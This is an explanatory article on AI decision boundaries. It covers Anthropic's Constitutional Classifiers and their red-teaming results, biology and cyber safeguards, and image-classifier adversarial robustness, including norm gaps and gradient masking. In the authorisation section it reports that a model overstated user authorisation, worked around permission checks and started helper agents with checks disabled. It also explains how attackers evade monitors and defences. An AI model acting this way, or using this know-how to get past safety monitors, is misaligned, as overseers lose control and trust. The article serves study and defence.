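Developers can also leave the model as it is and put the boundary in a separate monitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with Constitutional Classifiers. A written "constitution" lists what is and isn't allowed, and a language model uses it to generate examples for training the monitor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. To change the policy, the company can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the monitor.

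The first version, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It checked requests and responses separately. Testers later found that some attacks could get past both checks, because a response may look harmless until it is read with the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that judges the request and the response together. To save computing time, it has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude already produces internally while it writes:

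score = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of internal numbers, w is the list of weights and b is an offset, as in the two-coordinate example from the first section. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, where a separate language model gives its own score. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the second model's. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the second model tend to make different mistakes.

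The probe has to score a response before it is complete. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraphs and only one later turns harmful. Each training label applies to a whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight in the loss to the tokens (words or parts of words) where the probe's estimate of harm is highest. This lets the probe treat the opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the conversation turns harmful. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a refusal.

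Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows computation relative to the earlier design.

| Monitor | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
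| Request and response together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in compute. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

Refusals fell less than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. The company compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first published version's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. But the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% refused by the earlier design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Still, all these rates are low. The final design refuses 500 of every million requests, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

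The evidence on security is encouraging but rests on few discovered flaws. At the earlier design's rate, testers would find 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. No tester found an attack on the final system that worked for all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found such an attack on the two-stage system without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

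### Moving the boundary after release

Refusal rates are harder to keep low when the monitor has to cover a broad subject. When Anthropic launched its more capable model Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because it thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic sent blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, which is a form of abstention with a useful fallback. It reported at launch that the safeguards for all subjects together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

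The threshold for blocking a request depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, Elkan's rule sets the threshold at a 0.01% chance of harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the monitor blocks anyway. This margin lies only on the harmless side of the true border, unlike the margins discussed so far.

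In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the monitor. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new monitor still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but does not report how often the monitor misses them.

Better training data can't settle all of the remaining cases. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and someone with bad intentions might ask the same questions they do. Fable 5 therefore still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

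Some boundaries move because the policy changes. Claude Opus 5 has largely the same safeguards as Fable 5, but Anthropic decided to let it look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still may not do so in compiled programs, where attackers more commonly use such searches. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. The same request can therefore be allowed under one policy and refused under another, even if the monitor is equally accurate.

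Users can also dispute whether a boundary should exist. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to limits on how well Fable 5 would help with developing advanced language models. The limits were meant to keep Claude from speeding up competitors' work, and at first users could not see when they applied. Anthropic apologised for the invisible safeguards in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them secure would temporarily cause more false alarms. A visible refusal gives attackers the same kind of information that decision-based attacks on image classifiers use.

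### When permission depends on who asks

The right decision can also depend on facts outside the request. Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 can therefore answer a question about a software flaw that would be blocked on Fable 5.

AI agents face this problem whenever they decide whether an action is authorised. Suppose an agent receives the message "The owner has approved deleting these files." The message reads the same whether it is true or false, so the distance between the authorised and unauthorised requests is zero under any measure of text. Training on the wording cannot separate them. The agent needs other information, such as a record of who is logged in and what that person may do.

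There is less evidence about this boundary than about refusals in conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at resisting claims of authorisation it could not verify. It also sometimes worked around broken permission checks, including by overstating what the user had authorised. In less than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the checks turned off. A permission check that relies on the agent's account of its instructions can therefore fail even without an outside attacker, so the record of what a user has approved should be kept where the agent can't change it.

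## What do better-separated boundaries cost, and where do they fail?

Pushing decision boundaries away from ordinary inputs usually causes over-refusal in language models and lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers. Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

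### The loss in accuracy

The table shows the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the leaderboard's four test settings. Each column uses different ordinary models as the baseline.

| Test setting | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar network | Same network only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ budget 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
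| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The first column shows how far a robust classifier falls behind the best alternative, which is what a company choosing a classifier wants to know. But the best ordinary models also have different designs, so that column includes differences unrelated to robustness. Comparing similar networks comes closer to measuring the effect of the training itself, and on ImageNet it halves the gap.

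The matched figures are uncertain too. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, *VanillaBench* found no result for the same network with ordinary training, so it used a related network. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.3%, and the larger network could probably beat that. On ImageNet, it uses ordinary networks trained with their original recipes, although improved recipes exist. Both choices probably make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The last column excludes the approximate matches, which leaves only nine or ten models in two of the settings.

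The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average. MeanSparse, which led the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it still makes 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and fool MeanSparse as often as AutoAttack does, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall until attacks reach about 7% of inputs. But if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an error on an unaltered image, MeanSparse is the better choice once attacks exceed 0.8% of inputs.

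### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which vary widely but on average lean slightly towards the correct label. If there are 3,072 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average lean of 0.054, combining them identifies the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by about 0.11 can reverse the lean of all the weak features but can't flip the strong one.

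Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs.

1. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is misleading and the weak ones are right. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
2. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look the same way, with the strong feature pointing to one label and the weak ones to the other. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these as well.
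3. But here the strong feature is right. The classifier therefore gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of inputs right under attack.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Gaining the last few points of accuracy therefore means losing nearly all the robustness. More training data would not help, because accuracy and robustness conflict in the task itself.

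Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many. This fits their explanation if ordinary networks need a lot of data to learn the weak features.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, if one of the altered inputs occurred naturally, the odds would be millions to one in favour of the label the attacker wanted. On this view, the attacker has changed the input's true class, so the classifier's new label is correct. But if the correct label is the one people would give, and they recognise the object by its strong feature alone, then the class has not changed and the classifier is wrong.

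Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real classes are close enough together to cause such a conflict. In four image datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, it was 0.094, three times the budget, after they excluded three faulty images out of about 73,000.

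They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. It picks the class that contains the nearest possible image. An unaltered image is at least 2r from every other class, so after a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27 brightness steps.

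This shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these collections, but not that a network can learn to achieve both. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, and Yang's group could only measure the images in the collections. Separation is also a weak condition. If these photographs had been labelled at random, most would probably still be far apart, but no classifier could predict the labels of new ones.

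Yang's group argues that the loss in accuracy comes from current training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

In November 2026, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, analysed tasks without any gap between the classes. They define the *boundary susceptibility* B of a classifier as the chance that a random input has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Let E be the classifier's extra errors on unaltered inputs, compared with the best possible classifier. Its extra errors under attack then satisfy

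½ × (E + B) ≤ extra errors under attack ≤ E + B

Here, "errors" are shares of all inputs, and both comparisons are with the best possible classifier when there is no attack. This inequality holds for any task with two options. The paper's other results assume that inputs occur throughout the input space without extreme concentrations, that the probability of each option changes smoothly from input to input, and that the two options are almost equally likely for only a limited share of inputs. Under these assumptions, attacks cause extra errors in the hardest tasks even if the designer knows all the probabilities exactly.

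A small example shows why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and option A is usually right except in one stretch of length 0.02, where option B is right 60% of the time. A classifier that switches to B in that stretch reduces its errors by (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.02 = 0.4% of all inputs. But the switch creates two boundaries, so an attacker who can shift inputs by 0.01 can flip the choice throughout the stretch and for 0.01 on either side, which is 4% of all inputs. A classifier that chooses A everywhere is therefore more accurate under attack, though slightly less accurate otherwise.

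Zhang and his co-authors prove that, for some attack sizes, a classifier that learns as fast as possible for ordinary accuracy can't also learn as fast as possible for robustness. In their one-dimensional example, the attacker's reach shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. The lowest possible extra error under attack is proportional to n^(−3/8), but for a classifier with the best ordinary accuracy it is proportional to n^(−1/3). With a million examples, the second error is 1.8 times the first, ignoring constants. The conflict is mild in this case, and both errors tend to zero as n grows.

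The 2020 and 2026 results are compatible because the first assumes a gap between the classes and the second assumes there is none. Benchmark datasets leave out most ambiguous images, so they fit the first assumption better. The second is more realistic for road cameras, which record half-hidden signs and distant shapes that might be people. Most of the present loss on benchmarks is therefore probably avoidable in principle, but some loss is likely to remain wherever ambiguous inputs are common.

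### How far compute and data can close the gap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much larger networks and more data would help on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the results with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

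where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it depends on how realistic the generated images are.

The formula helped them use compute better. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and took as much compute to train. Their largest run reached 73.7%, and MeanSparse, which uses the same network design, was only 1.6 points higher.

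According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics chips that were standard in 2024. The largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extrapolates far beyond any network that Bartoldson's group trained and assumes that training methods don't improve, so it is better evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is impractical than that 90% is a fixed limit.

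Model size also seems to matter more than the amount of data for other kinds of image change. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Its tests used corruptions and other changes made without access to the model, so the figures don't apply to worst-case attacks.

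*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger language models without safety training were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but each example required more compute. In every model studied, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did, although the paper suggests that large adversarially trained models might reverse this in the long run.

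*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) measured the compute needed to reduce a strong attack's success rate to 10% while keeping accuracy within two points of its starting value. On two text-classification tasks, this compute grew as model size to the power of 0.35 and 0.40, so a model ten times as large would need only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute for its defence. But in one comparison, training against a weaker attack that tries random tokens did not reach the target at any model size, so scale did not make up for the weaker training attack.

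### Boundaries that are too far away

Bartoldson's group also looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer fitted their original label. An altered picture of a horse, for example, might look like a different animal. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same supposedly wrong answer.

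To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would have to keep answering "horse" for a picture that no longer looks like one. Florian Tramèr's group had found this failure, called excessive invariance, in a certified digit classifier. Bartoldson's results suggest that the usual attack budget of eight brightness steps is also too large for some photographs. An attack on a robust network has to alter what the picture shows, and on small images eight steps can be enough to do that.

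Yang's group found that the smallest distance between two handwritten digits of different classes was 0.737, so a budget of more than about 0.37, half that distance, can't be right for every digit. The certified classifier's budget of 0.4 exceeded this limit.

Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly. Removing a fixed set of images is only a partial remedy, because an attack on another network would spoil different images.

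### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

A boundary can be far from an input in one norm and close in another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out the standard inequalities between norms. If a classifier withstands every change of up to 8/255 per colour value, these inequalities guarantee only that it withstands changes whose total size (the ℓ₁ norm) is at most 8/255. The usual ℓ₁ budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which is almost 400 times as large and enough to turn four black pixels completely white.

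*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) attacked 30 published robust models in four norms, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows the robust accuracy of six of the CIFAR-10 models. The ℓ₀ norm counts how many places in the image change, however large each change is.

| Norm used in training | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ₂ at 0.5 | ℓ₁ at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, most robust in ℓ∞ overall | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
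| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ₂, ResNet-18 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ℓ₁ | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| ℓ₀ | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

The two ResNet-18 networks are the easiest to compare because the same researchers trained both. Training against ℓ₂ attacks instead of ℓ∞ attacks lowered robustness to ℓ∞ attacks by 13 points but raised robustness to ℓ₁ attacks by 39. Training against all three norms at once gave no clear advantage over training against ℓ₂ alone.

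An attacker who can choose the norm will use the one the model defends against least well. *S2O* (2026) measures *union accuracy*, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attacks in every norm tested, and notes that it can't exceed the model's accuracy in its weakest norm. Union accuracy for the model in the first row is therefore at most 7.8%.

Robustness sometimes carries over to norms not used in training. Of two ImageNet models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, one had 31.3% robust accuracy against ℓ₂ attacks and 40.7% against ℓ₁ attacks, while the other had 4.8% and 8.1%. This difference would have been hard to predict from their ℓ∞ accuracies of 51.3% and 45.3%.

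Talluri tested ten leaderboard models and found that accuracy in the weakest norm was on average 23.5 points below accuracy in ℓ∞. This gap is smaller than the one in the first row, probably because Talluri's tests included much smaller ℓ₁ budgets. Talluri also cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

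Rankings can also depend on the budget within a single norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. They therefore recommend plotting robust accuracy against the budget and comparing whole curves.

### When attacks fail for the wrong reason

A reported margin can also overstate the true distance to the boundary. Under gradient masking, attacks fail because the gradient of the score is hidden or misleading, even though the boundary is still close to the input. Defensive distillation masked the gradient by making it vanish.

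Rounding has the same effect. Suppose the earlier linear system, with the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, first rounds each coordinate to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input (3, 1) then leaves the score at exactly 8, so the computed slope is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the boundary has hardly moved. An attacker can ignore the rounding and use the original weights to choose a direction. Lowering both coordinates by 1.2 brings the score to −0.4 and flips the choice.

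*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes gradient masking in networks that store their numbers at very low precision to save memory. Attackers can prepare the altered input on a full-precision copy, and these transferred attacks often have a higher success rate against the low-precision network than against an ordinary one. Masking can also result from random components or numerical instability. Attackers can average the gradient over many runs, replace the step that hides it with a smooth approximation, or use attacks that need no gradient. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls masking an artifact to avoid because it leaves the underlying weakness in place.

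*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes two studies that show how common the problem has been. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients and broke under attacks tailored to them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 more defences, and those broke too. Many of the designers had tested their defences, but not against attacks adapted to them.

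Talluri reports a similar failure from 2025, when researchers corrected the gradient calculation for defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, and the apparent robustness collapsed. This doesn't affect the certificates for smoothing with a diffusion model, because they rest on a proof rather than on attacks having failed.

An adaptive attack need not use gradients. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* was meant to catch malicious documents before a language model retrieved them. It relied entirely on one warning sign, which attackers could avoid triggering by leaving out a single formatting feature.

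*Model inversion* attacks reconstruct private training data from a model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) found that several defences against them also mainly disrupted the standard attack, and that simple adaptations recovered substantially more data. A model's adversarial robustness was a better predictor of how much data it leaked under the adapted attacks than under the standard one. Robust boundaries may therefore reduce privacy, an effect that tests with fixed attacks had partly hidden.

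### What an evaluation needs now

Since 2020, the central requirement for a test has been that the attacker knows how the defence works and can adapt to it. Researchers also look for signs of masking. The main sign, described in *Fluently Lying* (2026), is that attacks transferred from another model succeed more often than attacks with full access to the defended model. Full access should make an attack easier, so this result means the full-access attack is not working properly. An attack is also broken if it fails even when it can change the image without limit, because it could replace the image with one of another class.

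AutoAttack is hard to improve on in ℓ∞, the norm that most researchers train and test against. On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had not used to design their set of attacks, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. In ℓ₂, their set was stronger by an average of 1.5 points, and it lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Leaderboard figures for ℓ∞ are therefore probably close to what known gradient attacks can achieve, but figures for other norms are less certain.

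Further attacks can only lower a model's measured robustness, so researchers can reject a new defence early if it does worse after a third of the planned attacks than an established one does after all of them. A good early result proves much less. Scionis's attacks all rely on gradients, and the group warns that they can't fairly assess a defence that hides its gradients or includes steps that have no gradient. Such a defence needs an attack designed for it.
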